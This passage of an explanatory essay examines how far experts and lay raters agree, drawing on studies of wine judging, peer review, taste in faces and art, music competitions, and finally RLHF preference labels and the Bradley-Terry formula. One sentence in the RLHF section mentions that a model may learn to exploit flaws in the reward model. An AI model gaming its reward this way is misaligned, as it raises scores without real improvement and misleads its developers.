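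The index gives plausible results in jobs where there is some independent sign of skill. Weiss and colleagues report that in simulated air traffic control it fell as the number of aircraft rose. It also kept rising during training after the number of accidents had stopped falling, so it showed improvement that accident counts did not. Ergonomists who assessed patients' risk of arm disorders scored higher than students and members of other professions who make the same assessment. But Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that researchers had to know in advance who the experts were to choose these comparisons.

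A high score also doesn't show that a judge is responding to the right thing. Someone who ranked wines by the weight of the bottle would be consistent and discriminating. Gawel and Godden thought that judges in their own study may have been more consistent with red wines because they could see the colour. Deep colour often goes with strong flavour, so it is a reasonable cue, but a judge who relies on it will overrate a dark wine that tastes dull.

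Experts can also agree with one another and all be wrong, just as students who all round the numbers before multiplying can get the same wrong answer. Cortes and Lawrence argue that if reviewers are going to make mistakes, it may even be better for the mistakes to vary, because then committees won't all reject the same type of paper.

### Checking verdicts against what happened later

One possible check on peer reviewers' scores is how much the papers influence later research. Seven years after the 2014 experiment, Cortes and Lawrence counted citations of the papers submitted to that conference. Among the 414 accepted papers, they found no significant correlation between reviewers' scores and later citations (0.05). Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was 0.22. They concluded that reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones.

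The acceptance cut-off could contribute to this result, because accepted papers all have fairly high scores and a narrow range lowers any correlation, as it did at the Foundation Dam. Citations are also an imperfect measure of quality, since a rigorous paper on a neglected subject may attract few. But reviewers certainly missed some influential work, since the most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

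The reviewers' confidence in their reviews predicted citations better than their scores did, with a correlation of 0.25 among accepted papers. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clearly written papers both make reviewers more confident and get more citations. They suggest scoring clarity, rigour, originality and significance separately, then combining the scores using one set of weights. This would remove disagreement caused by reviewers using different weights, though the whole committee would still have to agree on the weights.

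Wine has no comparable check. Price can't serve as one because the judges' verdicts affect it. De Nicolò and Dubois cite research on French competitions in which wines with medals sold for 13% more. Chemical analysis can confirm that a wine contains cork taint, but it can't determine how much the taint should count against an otherwise excellent wine. If one judge repeatedly marks down a wine that the rest of the panel praises, she may be the only one to notice a fault, or she may dislike a quality that the others enjoy. More tastings would show that her verdict is stable, but not the reason for it.

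## How much of taste is shared and how much is private

Raters have fewer faults to miss in faces and abstract paintings than in wine, so stable disagreement about them is more likely to be a matter of taste. Psychologists have used both to divide stable preferences into shared taste, which people have in common, and private taste, which is particular to each person.

### Splitting a rating into parts

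Hönekopp (2006), in *Once More*, introduced the usual method in a study of facial attractiveness. It starts from the average of all the ratings and explains each rating's distance from that average by four things:

- what the item contributes for everyone;
- how generous the rater is in general;
- how this rater responds to this particular item;
- noise, which changes when the same rater sees the same item again.

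In one of his examples, raters on average give Peter 3, Paul 4 and Mary 5, but Anne always gives them 3, 4 and 7. The overall average is 4 and Anne's own average is 4.67, so her generosity is 0.67. Her 7 for Mary is therefore the overall 4, plus 1 because raters generally like Mary, plus 0.67 for Anne's generosity, plus 1.33 because Anne especially likes her. The noise is zero because Anne never changes her ratings.

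With many raters and items, the variance of each part measures how much it matters. If S is the variance between items and P is the variance in how raters respond to particular items, then

private share = P / (P + S).

Suppose the variance is 1 for items, 3 for raters' responses to particular items and 1 for noise. Excluding noise, the private share is 3 / (3 + 1), or 3/4. But a researcher who collects only one round of ratings can't separate taste from noise. After she removes the item and rater averages, a variance of 4 remains, and if she treats all of it as taste, she gets a private share of 4 / (4 + 1), or 4/5.

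The error can be much larger. If private taste had a variance of 1 and noise a variance of 3, one round would again suggest a private share of 4/5, although the true share would be 1/2. A second round separates the two, because only noise differs between a rater's two ratings of the same item. The variance of those differences is twice the noise variance. If the differences have a variance of 2, the noise variance is 1, and subtracting that from the remainder of 4 leaves 3 for private taste.

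The same share equals 1 − C/R, where C is consensus and R is reliability, the correlations used above for wine judges. In the example, two raters' scores correlate at 0.2 and one rater's repeated scores at 0.8, so the share is again 3/4.

### Whether generosity is a matter of taste

Another of Hönekopp's raters, Jessica, gives the three people 1, 2 and 3. She ranks them in the same order as the average ratings do, but scores each person two points lower. She may simply use the scale more strictly, which has nothing to do with taste, or she may find all three less attractive, which is part of her private taste. Hönekopp therefore reports the private share both with and without differences in how generously raters score overall. Including these differences adds their variance to both the numerator and the denominator, so it always raises the share.

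He also found some evidence that generosity is partly real. In one experiment he timed how long 100 students looked at faces as they rated them. They looked longer at attractive faces, and those who gave higher ratings overall also tended to look longer, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.31.

Whether a rater's generosity matters depends on what the ratings are for. Jessica and the average rater would pick the same person for a date, so generosity doesn't affect which option someone prefers. It does affect whether Jessica would choose any of them, since she might rather stay at home.

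### Faces and abstract paintings

Most researchers before Hönekopp had described taste in faces as largely shared. Their evidence was the reliability of average ratings, which can be high even when individuals agree little, as with wine panels. Hönekopp instead had people rate every photograph twice, a week apart. In his second experiment he included Asian, Black and white people among both the faces and the raters, expecting this to increase the influence of private taste.

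Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, used the same procedure with 95 women, mostly psychology students in Vienna. Each rated 100 abstract artworks and 100 male faces. The table gives the results for the women, about half of the group, who rated them by their own taste.

| Study | Raters | Items | Private share without generosity | Private share with generosity |
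|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hönekopp, experiment 1 | 31 | 77 white faces | 49% | 57% |
| Hönekopp, experiment 2 | 31 | 60 Asian, Black and white faces | 56% | 65% |
| Hönekopp, experiment 3 | 100 | 54 white faces | 44% | 57% |
| Leder and colleagues | about half of 95 | 100 male faces | 36% | 44% |
| Leder and colleagues | about half of 95 | 100 abstract artworks | 74% | 79% |

Leder and colleagues report that taste is about 40% private for faces and 75% private for abstract art. If they had stopped after one round and counted the noise as private taste, their data would have suggested about 50% and 81%.

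If ratings follow a bell curve and the noise is removed, these shares imply that two of these women would prefer the same face out of a pair about 72% of the time. For a pair of abstract paintings, the figure is about 58%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. In Hönekopp's second experiment, one rater ranked the face with the highest average rating first out of 60, while another ranked it thirtieth.

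Small differences between such estimates mean little. In a Princeton experiment, 19 people rated the beauty of 66 faces ten times each. Estimates of the private share based on two of the ten rounds ranged from about 0.4 to 0.6, depending on which two were used. The Vienna study found a much wider gap between faces and abstract art.

The other women in Vienna guessed how much people in general would like each item. Their average guesses matched the first group's average ratings almost perfectly for faces (a correlation of 0.98) but less well for paintings (0.64). The guesses about paintings also differed from woman to woman, with a private share of 68%. People who rate "aesthetic quality" may only be guessing what others like, but even then they would disagree about abstract art, because they have little idea what others like in it.

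### Natural things and artefacts

The leading interpretation is that people share their taste in natural things but not in human-made ones (Vessel, Maurer and colleagues, *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts*, 2018). In the paper's first experiment, participants agreed a good deal about faces and landscapes, but much less about artworks and the exteriors and interiors of buildings. The order was the same when people pressed keys rapidly to keep their favourite images on the screen, according to the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics' *Beautiful nature* (2018). The pattern is therefore not just due to how people use rating scales.

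In a second experiment, the same people judged natural landscapes and the outsides of buildings. They agreed more about the landscapes but were equally reliable with both, so noise doesn't explain the difference. Vessel and colleagues suggest that people value the same features in faces and landscapes because these matter to everyone's behaviour in similar ways, whereas the importance of buildings and artworks varies more from person to person.

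The difference between landscapes and buildings seems solid, but several other results don't fit a division between nature and artefacts. *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared*, a twin study by Bignardi, Smit and colleagues, found the most agreement about scenes, even though some of the scenes were construction sites and classrooms. The twins agreed least about "abstract images", which included satellite and electron microscope images. Many of these show natural things, but few viewers would recognise them.

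People also agree about everyday sights and sounds. In *"Taste typicality" is a foundational and multi-modal dimension of ordinary aesthetic experience*, Chen, Chang and colleagues (2022) asked 200 people to rate 88 images and 88 sounds, including beaches, brick walls, thunder and hair dryers. On average, a person's ratings correlated with everyone else's average at about 0.66 for images and 0.56 for sounds, and nobody's taste was opposite to the average.

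Gambles are the clearest example of something wholly artificial that people judge alike. In a master's thesis, *The Idiosyncrasy of Preferences Across Domains*, Deng (2022) had two groups of 100 Americans rate the attractiveness of 42 money gambles. One group also rated faces, and the other rated abstract art. Individual ratings correlated with the group's average at 0.82 for gambles, 0.67 for faces and 0.37 for art. People want the same thing from gambles. A gamble with a 25% chance of winning $3 and a 75% chance of losing $4 loses $2.25 on average, so hardly anyone wants it.

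Shared meaning or purpose explains these results better than naturalness does. A classroom or a losing bet means much the same to most people, while an abstract painting can mean very different things to different people. Leder and colleagues suggest that a Jackson Pollock might remind one viewer of an untidy desk and another of an untidy life. Such associations seem to go with liking. *Self-Relevance Predicts the Aesthetic Appeal of Real and Synthetic Artworks* found that how relevant people rated artworks to themselves predicted how appealing they found them. But people may also find personal meaning in a picture because they already like it.

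How much people agree depends on what they are asked as well as what they are judging. The Princeton researchers also asked 124 people online to rate the beauty of 50 faces, 50 computer-generated objects or 50 patterns of randomly coloured squares. Each person rated every item twice. The correlations were as follows.

| Items | Same rater, two rounds | Two different raters | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
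| Faces | 0.62 | 0.34 | about 45% of stable taste is private |
| Objects | 0.49 | 0.00 | nearly all stable taste is private |
| Patterns | 0.07 | 0.00 | hardly any stable taste |

Without the repeat ratings, the results for the objects and the patterns would have looked alike. People shared no taste about the objects' beauty, but they agreed strongly about which objects looked dangerous. *Determinants of Shared and Idiosyncratic Contributions to Judgments of Faces* (Albohn, Martinez and Todorov, 2024) similarly found that judgements of faces were mostly shared for directly observable qualities such as masculinity, but mostly individual for trustworthiness.

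### Familiarity and the range of quality

Familiarity might also explain why people agree more about faces than about abstract art. Everyone has a lifetime of practice at judging faces, as Leder and colleagues point out, while few people see much abstract art. But most city dwellers see buildings more often than mountain views, and people agree less about buildings, so the amount of exposure can't be the whole explanation.

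Having seen the same things may matter more. Mind Hacks' *Social influences on the beautiful face* (2008) describes a study by Bronstad and Russell in which family members and friends agreed more than others did about which faces were attractive. They may have learned from the same faces or from one another. Friends may also have had similar tastes before they met, and relatives share genes.

A more serious problem is that the private share depends on how much the items differ in quality. Hönekopp showed this by splitting the faces from his three experiments into two sets, the middle half by average rating and the top and bottom quarters together. With the same raters, the private share averaged 84% for the middle set and 35% for the extremes. The variance in private responses hardly changed, at 0.64 and 0.68, but the variance between faces rose from 0.13 to 1.26. Any figure for the private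 share therefore applies only to a particular set of faces and raters.

Many image collections cover a narrow range of beauty. Parraga, Penacchio and colleagues (2025), in *Aesthetics Without Semantics*, note that people don't enter ugly pictures in photography contests. In the best-known database of contest photographs, most average ratings fall between 4.5 and 6.5 out of 10, and even the lowest-rated pictures are arguably beautiful.

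This problem can explain only part of the difference between art and faces. Leder and colleagues used pilot ratings to choose images that varied in appeal, but the variance between items was still smaller for paintings (0.46) than for faces (1.18). Private responses also varied about twice as much for paintings (1.34) as for faces (0.68), and Hönekopp's reanalysis suggests that the range of quality has little effect on this private variance. If the paintings had differed in average appeal as much as the faces did, their private share would have been 1.34 / (1.34 + 1.18), or 53%. That is well below the original 74% but well above the 36% for faces.

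Even this calculation may attribute too much to the range of quality. Average ratings can bunch together because the items are equally good, or because people disagree and their high and low ratings cancel out. Telling these apart would require a measure of quality that didn't come from the raters.

### Different weights and opposite tastes

Two people with different tastes may value the same features but weight them differently, like the judges who disagreed about clarity and originality in essays, or one may like a feature that the other dislikes. Higashi (2026) compared these possibilities in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, using ten public datasets with about 20,000 raters. He fitted statistical models to some people's ratings and tested how well the models predicted other people's ratings, given a few from each new person.

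A model in which people differed only in how much they valued each feature was generally enough to predict preferences for faces. For art, a model that also allowed opposite preferences predicted better. Among 553 people who rated artworks, 28% leaned the opposite way from the majority on the scale from abstract to figurative. Preferences ran continuously from one side to the other, so these people weren't a separate group. The proportion was much smaller when other people rated the same artworks, so the 28% is specific to the first set of raters.

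The earlier prediction was that experts who weight the criteria differently will still agree about works that are poor on every criterion. This assumes that everyone counts each criterion as a merit. If some people value what others count as a fault, they can disagree even about these works.

Weak agreement doesn't mean that people have opposite tastes. In Higashi's comparison, shared preferences were weakest for jokes, but allowing for opposite preferences improved the predictions very little.

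### What twins reveal about the sources of taste

Identical twins share nearly all their genes, and fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds usually grow up together. If identical twins resemble each other more than fraternal twins do, genes probably contribute. The simplest estimate of the genetic share of the variance is twice the difference between the two correlations, so correlations of 0.36 and 0.18 would give 36%.

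Bignardi and colleagues applied a fuller version of this analysis to ratings by 1,547 Australian twins, then checked the results for scenes and faces in a second sample of 1,231. They measured typicality, which is how closely a person's ratings follow the average, and rating bias, which is how high the person's ratings are overall. The table shows how much of the variation in each measure was attributed to genes in the first sample.

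| Images | Typicality | Rating bias |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes | 36% | 26% |
| Faces | 33% | 41% |
| Abstract images | none detected | 32% |

For typicality with abstract images, twins' shared environment accounted for 29% of the variance. Experiences unique to each twin and measurement error accounted for the rest.

Rating bias is another name for generosity. In the second sample, its genetic share stayed much the same after the researchers adjusted for how high people's ratings were on a task unrelated to beauty. Like Hönekopp's timings, this suggests that generosity is more than a habit in how people use the scale.

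But neither measure shows which images a person likes. Two people can be equally untypical and disagree completely, if one loves deserts and the other loves car parks. When Bignardi and colleagues compared the twins' ratings directly, the average correlation was 0.64 for identical twins, 0.60 for fraternal twins and 0.54 for unrelated people. Genes therefore have only a small effect on which images people prefer.

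Neuroscience News' *Why Beauty Really is in the Eye of the Beholder* reports an earlier analysis of the twins' ratings of faces, which attributed most differences in taste to experiences unique to each person. Bignardi and colleagues object that the analysis used something close to a measure of typicality, so it revealed little about where particular preferences come from. All these percentages apply only to the population studied. If everyone had the same upbringing and education, the genetic share would probably rise, because less of the variation would come from the environment.

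### Trained raters

Nearly all these results come from lay people saying what they liked or found attractive, not from experts judging quality. The women in Vienna answered only 35% of questions about art correctly. There is some evidence that training changes taste. Chen and colleagues cite research in which people with more art education had less typical preferences for harmony and symmetry. Parraga and colleagues cite work showing that experts connect quality more closely with originality and value challenging, emotionally provocative works more highly.

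As experts' tastes move away from the lay average, they could all come to admire the same difficult paintings, or each could develop a different specialised taste. To find out which happens, researchers would need to have trained and untrained people rate the same works twice, then compare the private share of taste in the two groups.

For experienced wine judges, the consensus of 0.41 and reliability of 0.73 given above yield a rough estimate of the private share of 1 − 0.41/0.73, or 44%. That is about the same as for lay people judging faces, although the wines and the faces may differ in how widely their quality varies. The 44% may also include consistent errors as well as taste.

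## Experiments on what makes people agree

Two critics may praise the same painting because both see its merits, or because they grew up with reproductions of it, read the same reviews or had the same teachers. Ratings alone can't separate these causes, since each makes the critics' verdicts more alike. Researchers have therefore kept the work the same, varied what people know about it or how often they have encountered it, and checked whether their judgements change.

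### Bourdieu on taste and class

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu made the best-known case that cultivated people agree because of their upbringing. In *Distinction* (1979) he drew on surveys of 1,217 people in France in the 1960s. For one question, they chose their three favourites from a list of 16 pieces of music. About a third of university teachers and artists chose Bach's *Well-Tempered Clavier*, compared with about 1% of manual workers. About half of the manual workers chose Strauss's *Blue Danube*, but hardly any of the teachers and artists did.

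Bourdieu argued that children in educated families learn early to focus on a work's form more than its subject or use, and that schools then reward them for it. He called this know-how "cultural capital" because, like money, it helps people get jobs, spouses and respect. It only does so while it is scarce, so we would expect people of high status to move on to something else when a work becomes popular. On Bourdieu's account, a professor sincerely enjoys Bach, but she does so because of her upbringing.

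If he is right, people with similar schooling should agree with one another and disagree with equally attentive people from other backgrounds. Hiding the artist's name would not change this, because people would still have the preferences they learned through their schooling.

The surveys also fit Hume's view, which suggests that educated listeners prefer Bach because practice lets them hear more in the music. The link between class and taste has also changed since the 1960s. The American sociologists Richard Peterson and Roger Kern reported in 1996 that lovers of classical music and opera in the United States came to like more kinds of popular music between 1982 and 1992. A follower of Bourdieu can reply that broad taste is now the mark of status. That may be right, but a theory that counts both narrow and broad taste as signs of class is hard to test with surveys.

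### Copying in the Music Lab

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts directly tested the effect of copying. They set up a website, the Music Lab, where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they wanted. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others also saw how many earlier participants had downloaded each song. The site randomly assigned each person in this second group to one of eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting from zero, so the researchers could compare how popular the same songs became in each world.

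To measure how unpredictable a song's success was, the researchers compared its share of the downloads in each of the 28 pairs formed by the eight worlds, then averaged the differences. If people had ignored the download counts, these differences would have been about as large as those between random halves of the group that saw no counts. They were larger, and popular songs also took a bigger share of the downloads. Both effects grew in a second experiment, in which the site listed songs in order of popularity instead of placing them randomly in a grid.

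Songs that did well without the counts also tended to do well with them. The best rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Duncan Watts later gave the example of "Lockdown" by the band 52metro, which ranked 26th among people who saw no counts, first in one of the eight worlds and 40th in another.

"Best" here means most popular among people who chose independently, most of whom came from a website for teenagers. The experiment therefore shows that copying can distort a group's shared taste but seldom overturns a strong preference. It can't show whether the group's favourites were good songs.

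In 2008, Salganik and Watts showed new participants a reversed popularity ranking of songs. Many songs kept their false positions, but the very best recovered over time.

In 2012 Coco Krumme and colleagues reanalysed the original data and found that the counts affected which songs people listened to, but not whether they downloaded a song once they had heard it. If so, the counts influenced what participants paid attention to more than how they judged it. But other people's opinions can affect judgements too. Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor (2013) randomly gave a false first vote to some of 101,281 comments on a news site where readers vote on comments. A false vote in favour raised a comment's final score by 25% on average, but readers soon corrected false votes against.

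Salganik and colleagues point out that influence makes people within one world seem to agree more about which songs are good, while people in different worlds agree less. Outside the laboratory there is only one world, so a critic who finds that everyone admires the same novels can't check whether people would have admired others if the early reviews had been different.

### Familiarity and the canon

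In *Experimental Philosophy of Aesthetics* (2015), Cova, Garcia and Liao contrast two explanations of why people agree that certain famous artists are good. Philosophers of art tend to think people respond to the works' value, while researchers in other fields tend to credit social forces. In 2003, the psychologist James Cutting tested one such force, the "mere exposure effect", people's tendency to like things more after encountering them repeatedly.

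Cutting chose 66 pairs of Impressionist pictures, each pair by the same artist and in a similar style. He then counted how often each picture appeared in the books of Cornell University's libraries. When 166 students chose between the pictures in each pair, they preferred the more frequently reproduced one 59% of the time, although they said they recognised fewer than 3% of the images. Children aged six to nine had no such preference (51%).

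Publishers may reproduce better pictures more often, so Cutting also ran a test in which he controlled how often students saw the pictures. Over 21 lectures he showed another class pictures from 51 of the pairs for about two seconds each, without comment. The students saw the rarer picture of each pair four times and the more common one once. They then preferred the more common picture 48% of the time, compared with 57% for the same pairs in the earlier class.

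The drop of nine percentage points is hard to explain if students respond only to quality. Cutting went further and argued that exposure alone explains all his results. But exposure could change preferences by nine points and still be only one of several influences on them. The two classes also took the course in different years, and he didn't assign students to them at random.

Nearly all the pictures were also by admired painters. If looking again helps people notice merits, repeated viewing should make them like good pictures more, but not bad ones. Meskin, Moore and colleagues (2013) tested this in *How do you know if ‘bad’ art really is bad?* with landscapes by John Everett Millais, a respected Victorian painter, and Thomas Kinkade, an American whose glowing cottages critics despise. Of more than 100 students at the University of Leeds, some saw paintings during their classes, either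 once or four or five times, and a control group saw none. Both groups then rated how much they liked every painting.

In one experiment, students liked Kinkade's paintings less when they had seen them more often. The University of Leeds press release *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it* says that students came to like the Millais paintings more, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Philosophy of Art and Aesthetics* (2024), that rise was not statistically significant. The experiment is therefore good evidence that familiarity doesn't always increase liking, but weaker evidence that familiarity helps people recognise good art.

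Two painters are also too few to stand for good and bad art. Kinkade's pictures are sweet and brightly lit, and people may tire of sweetness whether or not it is a fault. In 1972, Philip Brickman and colleagues found that repeated exposure could raise or lower people's liking for abstract paintings, depending on their first reaction. On Bourdieu's account, university students may have learned to look down on pictures like Kinkade's. Repeating the experiment with more painters and with viewers from different backgrounds would help separate these explanations.

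Meskin and colleagues suggest, as a rough test, that a work is probably bad if people like it less the more they see it. While choosing pictures for a follow-up, they considered using some deliberately crude paintings by Armen Eloyan as examples of bad art, but dropped the paintings because they came to like them more over time. Excluding such cases is reasonable if the test works, but a follow-up that excludes them can't show that it works.

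The philosopher Bence Nanay doubts that either experiment bears on whether quality is real. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he objects that the students gave quick reactions, whereas judging art usually takes time and thought. He adds that seeing a painting repeatedly changed how much people liked it, but nobody had shown that it changed how much they liked other paintings in the same style. The students also reported only how much they liked the paintings, not how good they thought they were.

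### The order in which pianists play

Competition jurors are experts who listen closely, unlike students glancing at slides. At the Queen Elisabeth Competition in Brussels, one of the most prestigious for piano and violin, finalists draw lots to decide when they play, so a pianist's place in the order doesn't depend on how good she is. In *The Queen Elisabeth Musical Competition* (1996), Renato Flôres and Victor Ginsburgh examined whether the playing order affected the results.

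In *The reliability/validity of cognitive/emotional approaches to the evaluation of musical performance*, Parncutt (2018) describes an analysis of data on 120 violinists and 132 pianists in 21 competitions. Musicians who played near the start were less likely to win, and those who played on the last day had a better chance. Jurors may come to like the pieces as they hear them again, remember recent performances more vividly, or start with expectations that nobody can meet.

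In *Efficiency and inefficiency in the ranking in competitions* (2001), Herbert Glejser and Bruno Heyndels also reported strong evidence of bias in the competition's rankings from 1956 to 1999. Their data overlap with the earlier set, so their study is only partly a replication. Wändi Bruine de Bruin provided more independent support in 2005, when she found that later performers also got higher marks in figure skating and the Eurovision Song Contest.

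In *Expert opinion and compensation*, Ginsburgh and van Ours (2003) used the random order of performance to test whether a high rank itself helps a pianist's career. Highly ranked pianists go on to better careers, but this could be because they are better pianists. Pianists who draw a late slot tend to be ranked higher, though on average they are no more talented than those who draw an early one. If they also have better careers, their higher ranking must be the reason, provided the slot doesn't help them in some other way. Ginsburgh and van Ours studied eleven piano competitions and concluded that a high rank does improve a pianist's later success, whatever the reason for the rank.

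As in the Music Lab experiment, early luck can lead to lasting success. If a promoter books a prizewinner and a critic then praises her, they may seem to confirm the jury's verdict when both are partly following it.

Jurors can have this bias and still hear the difference between good and bad playing. All the finalists are excellent, so a small advantage is enough to change their order.

### Watching a performance without the sound

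In a study published in 2013, the psychologist Chia-Jung Tsay showed people six-second clips of the top three finalists in ten international music competitions and asked them to pick the winner of each. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. Professional musicians picked the actual winner about 47% of the time from silent video, 26% from sound alone and 30% from video with sound. Untrained people did about as well as the professionals.

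Tsay's experiment does not prove that juries judge by sight, because her participants were guessing what a jury had decided after hearing whole performances. Six seconds of sound may reveal little about three excellent pianists, while their movements may show confidence, which could go with better playing. When Samuel Mehr, Daniel Scannell and Ellen Winner repeated the experiment in 2018, they got the same result with Tsay's clips but not consistently with new ones.

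Experiments that pair one soundtrack with different performers on screen are easier to interpret. Parncutt describes one by Klaus-Ernst Behne and Clemens Wöllner in which the pianist's appearance strongly affected ratings. In another, by Charles Elliott, raters watched four flautists and four trumpeters and gave lower average ratings to black and female players. Some of these effects depend on who is judging. Charlene Ryan and Joel Wapnick found no clear or consistent bias towards attractive pianists among highly expert raters.

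Whether juries should ignore what they see depends partly on what they are judging. Gestures can help express the music, and audiences watch as well as listen, so movement may be a legitimate criterion. Skin colour is not a legitimate criterion, but a prejudice about it that every juror shares makes their verdicts agree more closely.

### Wine with and without a price

Price can change how much people enjoy a wine. Hilke Plassmann and colleagues (2008) told 20 volunteers that they were tasting five Cabernet Sauvignons at different prices. There were only three wines, and the volunteers tasted two of them twice, with a different price each time. They liked the same wine more when it had the higher price. Activity also rose in a part of the brain associated with pleasure, which suggests that they enjoyed the wine more and weren't just saying so. When they tasted the wines again without prices,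 the difference disappeared.

That was a small study of ordinary drinkers, but later experiments partly support it. Christoph Werner and colleagues (2021) served wine to 140 people at a public event. People liked a cheap wine more when its label showed four times the real price, but they didn't like an expensive wine any less when its label showed a quarter of the real price.

Robin Goldstein and colleagues (2008) collected 6,175 ratings from about 500 people who tasted 523 wines blind, without knowing the prices, which ranged from $1.65 to $150. Untrained drinkers liked expensive wines slightly less than cheap ones. If one wine cost ten times as much as another, they would be expected to score it about four points lower on a 100-point scale, while people with wine training would be expected to score it about seven points higher. The evidence for the trained tasters' figure is weaker, because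 only a small minority of the tasters had any training.

This result has two plausible explanations. Training may teach people to notice merits that make good wine worth paying for, or it may teach them to like the style winemakers use for expensive bottles, such as more oak or tannin. Blind tasting can't decide between them, because hiding the label doesn't remove the effects of training. And because experts' verdicts affect prices, a trained taster who prefers expensive wine may only be agreeing with other experts.

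### When agreement is evidence of quality

All these influences can produce agreement that has little to do with quality, and this can make a joint verdict much weaker evidence that a work is good or bad. Suppose half of a set of works are good, and each judge classifies a work correctly 70% of the time, whether it is good or bad. Five judges all call one work good.

| How the five judges reached their verdicts | Separate opinions | Probability that the work is good |
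|---|---|---|
| Each judged alone | 5 | 99% |
| They belong to three schools whose members always agree | 3 | 93% |
| Four copied the first | 1 | 70% |

If two answers are equally likely at the start and n judges, each right 70% of the time, independently choose the same one, the probability that they are right is 0.7ⁿ / (0.7ⁿ + 0.3ⁿ). More judges raise this probability only if they add separate opinions, so a hundred who copy the first provide no more evidence than the first alone.

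The experiments suggest three checks to make when judges agree. The judges should reach their verdicts without knowing one another's, unlike the Music Lab's listeners. They should not know the price, the reputation or anything else irrelevant to the work. They should also have trained in different traditions, because people with the same teachers can make the same mistakes without conferring.

Asmat, Borowiecki and Law compared the jury's first prize with the audience's prize in 370 editions of classical music competitions from 1979 to 2021. The same person won both almost 40% of the time overall, 75% in conducting and only 27% in piano. Audiences usually have less training than juries, so this is agreement between different kinds of judges. But both groups see the same gestures and hear the finalists in the same order, so shared biases may explain some of their agreement. The percentages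 also depend on the number of finalists, because chance alone would produce agreement 17% of the time with six finalists and 33% with three.

In the Paris tasting of 1976, nine French judges tasted French and Californian wines and put a Californian wine first among both the reds and the whites. The wines had no labels, so the judges weren't following reputation or national pride. Yet the judges were all French, and the Californians had used French grape varieties and many French methods, so the tasting drew on one tradition. The result shows that American winemakers could meet a French standard, but not that the standard was a good one.

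In 1965, Irvin Child and Leon Siroto asked whether American art experts would rank photographs of masks made by the BaKwele, a people of central Africa, in the same way as BaKwele carvers and other men who knew the masks well. The two groups agreed more than chance would predict. Copying is unlikely to explain the agreement, but the Americans' training was not wholly separate from the African tradition, because African sculpture had influenced modern Western art.

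Even when people judge completely independently, their agreement shows only that something in the object pleases people with very different histories. A worldwide preference for strawberries over peaches would still be only a preference. For someone like Hume, quality in art is this ability to please very different people, but a critic who thinks quality is something more needs a further argument.

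### Separating discernment from a house style

Training probably teaches people to notice more and also passes on the preferences of their school or profession. A wine student, for example, learns to detect cork taint and also learns which wines her teachers admire, and both make her agree more with her classmates.

A triangle test measures whether a taster can reliably detect a difference, whatever she thinks of it. She receives three glasses, two of them from the same bottle, and has to find the odd one out. To test whether schools teach a house style, researchers could assign beginners at random to two schools with different traditions, then have everyone judge the same works blind. Random assignment would also avoid the problem in Mill's test, where only people who already like opera stay long enough to become judges of it.

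Suppose the beginners' verdicts correlate at 0.2 before training. After training, the correlation is 0.5 between students of the same school and 0.3 between students of different schools. Training has raised agreement across schools by 0.1, which may reflect discernment or something both schools happen to teach. The additional 0.2 within each school reflects its house style. If agreement had risen only within schools, the whole increase would reflect house style.

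Until someone runs such an experiment, an expert's training is still a better reason to trust her account of what a work contains than her judgement of how good it is.

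## How preference labels become a training signal

Companies that train AI systems on human judgement mostly collect verdicts on writing rather than descriptions of it. A labeller, a person paid or asked to judge AI outputs, reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The record of that choice is a preference label. It usually leaves out her reasons, how much better she thought the answer was, and whether she would choose it again.

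### From a choice between two answers to a score

The standard way to train on these labels is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which all the leading labs use, according to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026). Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual steps:

1. Developers take a language model that has learned to predict text and train it further on good answers written by people.
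2. Labellers compare pairs of answers that models have produced.
3. Developers use the labels to fit a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a score predicting how highly people would rate it. It is often a language model whose last layer they have replaced with one that outputs a single number.
4. They train the first model to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from how it answered before. Without the penalty, it may learn to exploit flaws in the reward model instead of improving.

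Developers collect comparisons because people often find comparing two answers much easier than writing an ideal one. Some developers train directly on the labels without a separate reward model, but the most common way of doing this uses the same formula for turning choices into scores as reward model training does.

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published that formula in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

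P(a labeller prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change it.

To fit the reward model, developers choose scores that make the collected labels most probable. If 60% of the labels for a pair favour A, the formula has to produce 0.6, so A's score must be ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, higher than B's. Developers often collect only one label per pair, so the reward model has to learn what the chosen answers have in common across many pairs.

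As Liu and colleagues point out, the formula assumes that all labellers share the same preferences and differ only by chance. Under that assumption, a split vote can only mean that the two answers are close in quality. Hume explained some disagreements about art in this way, but he also allowed for differences of temperament, which the formula does not account for. A common extension gives each labeller a reliability number for how closely their choices follow the scores. It still assumes a single ranking, so someone who consistently prefers what the majority dislikes looks like an unreliable judge.

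### Noise and taste produce the same 60%

Three very different groups of labellers could all favour A in 60% of their labels.

| Labellers | Fitted gap | Two different labellers agree | One labeller repeats her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks A six times in ten | 0.41 | 52% | 52% |
| 40% always pick A, 20% always pick B, 40% toss a coin | 0.41 | 52% | 80% |
| 60% always pick A, 40% always pick B | 0.41 | 52% | 100% |

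The disagreement is all noise in the first group and all stable in the last. In every row, two labellers chosen at random agree 52% of the time (36% both pick A and 16% both pick B), and the reward model is the same. Only the last column differs, so the developers could not tell which group they had by collecting more labels from new people.

The last column also shows how much of the disagreement is stable. The repeat rate is 0.52 + 2V, where V is the variance between labellers in their probability of picking A. V is 0 in the first group, 0.14 in the second and 0.24 in the third.

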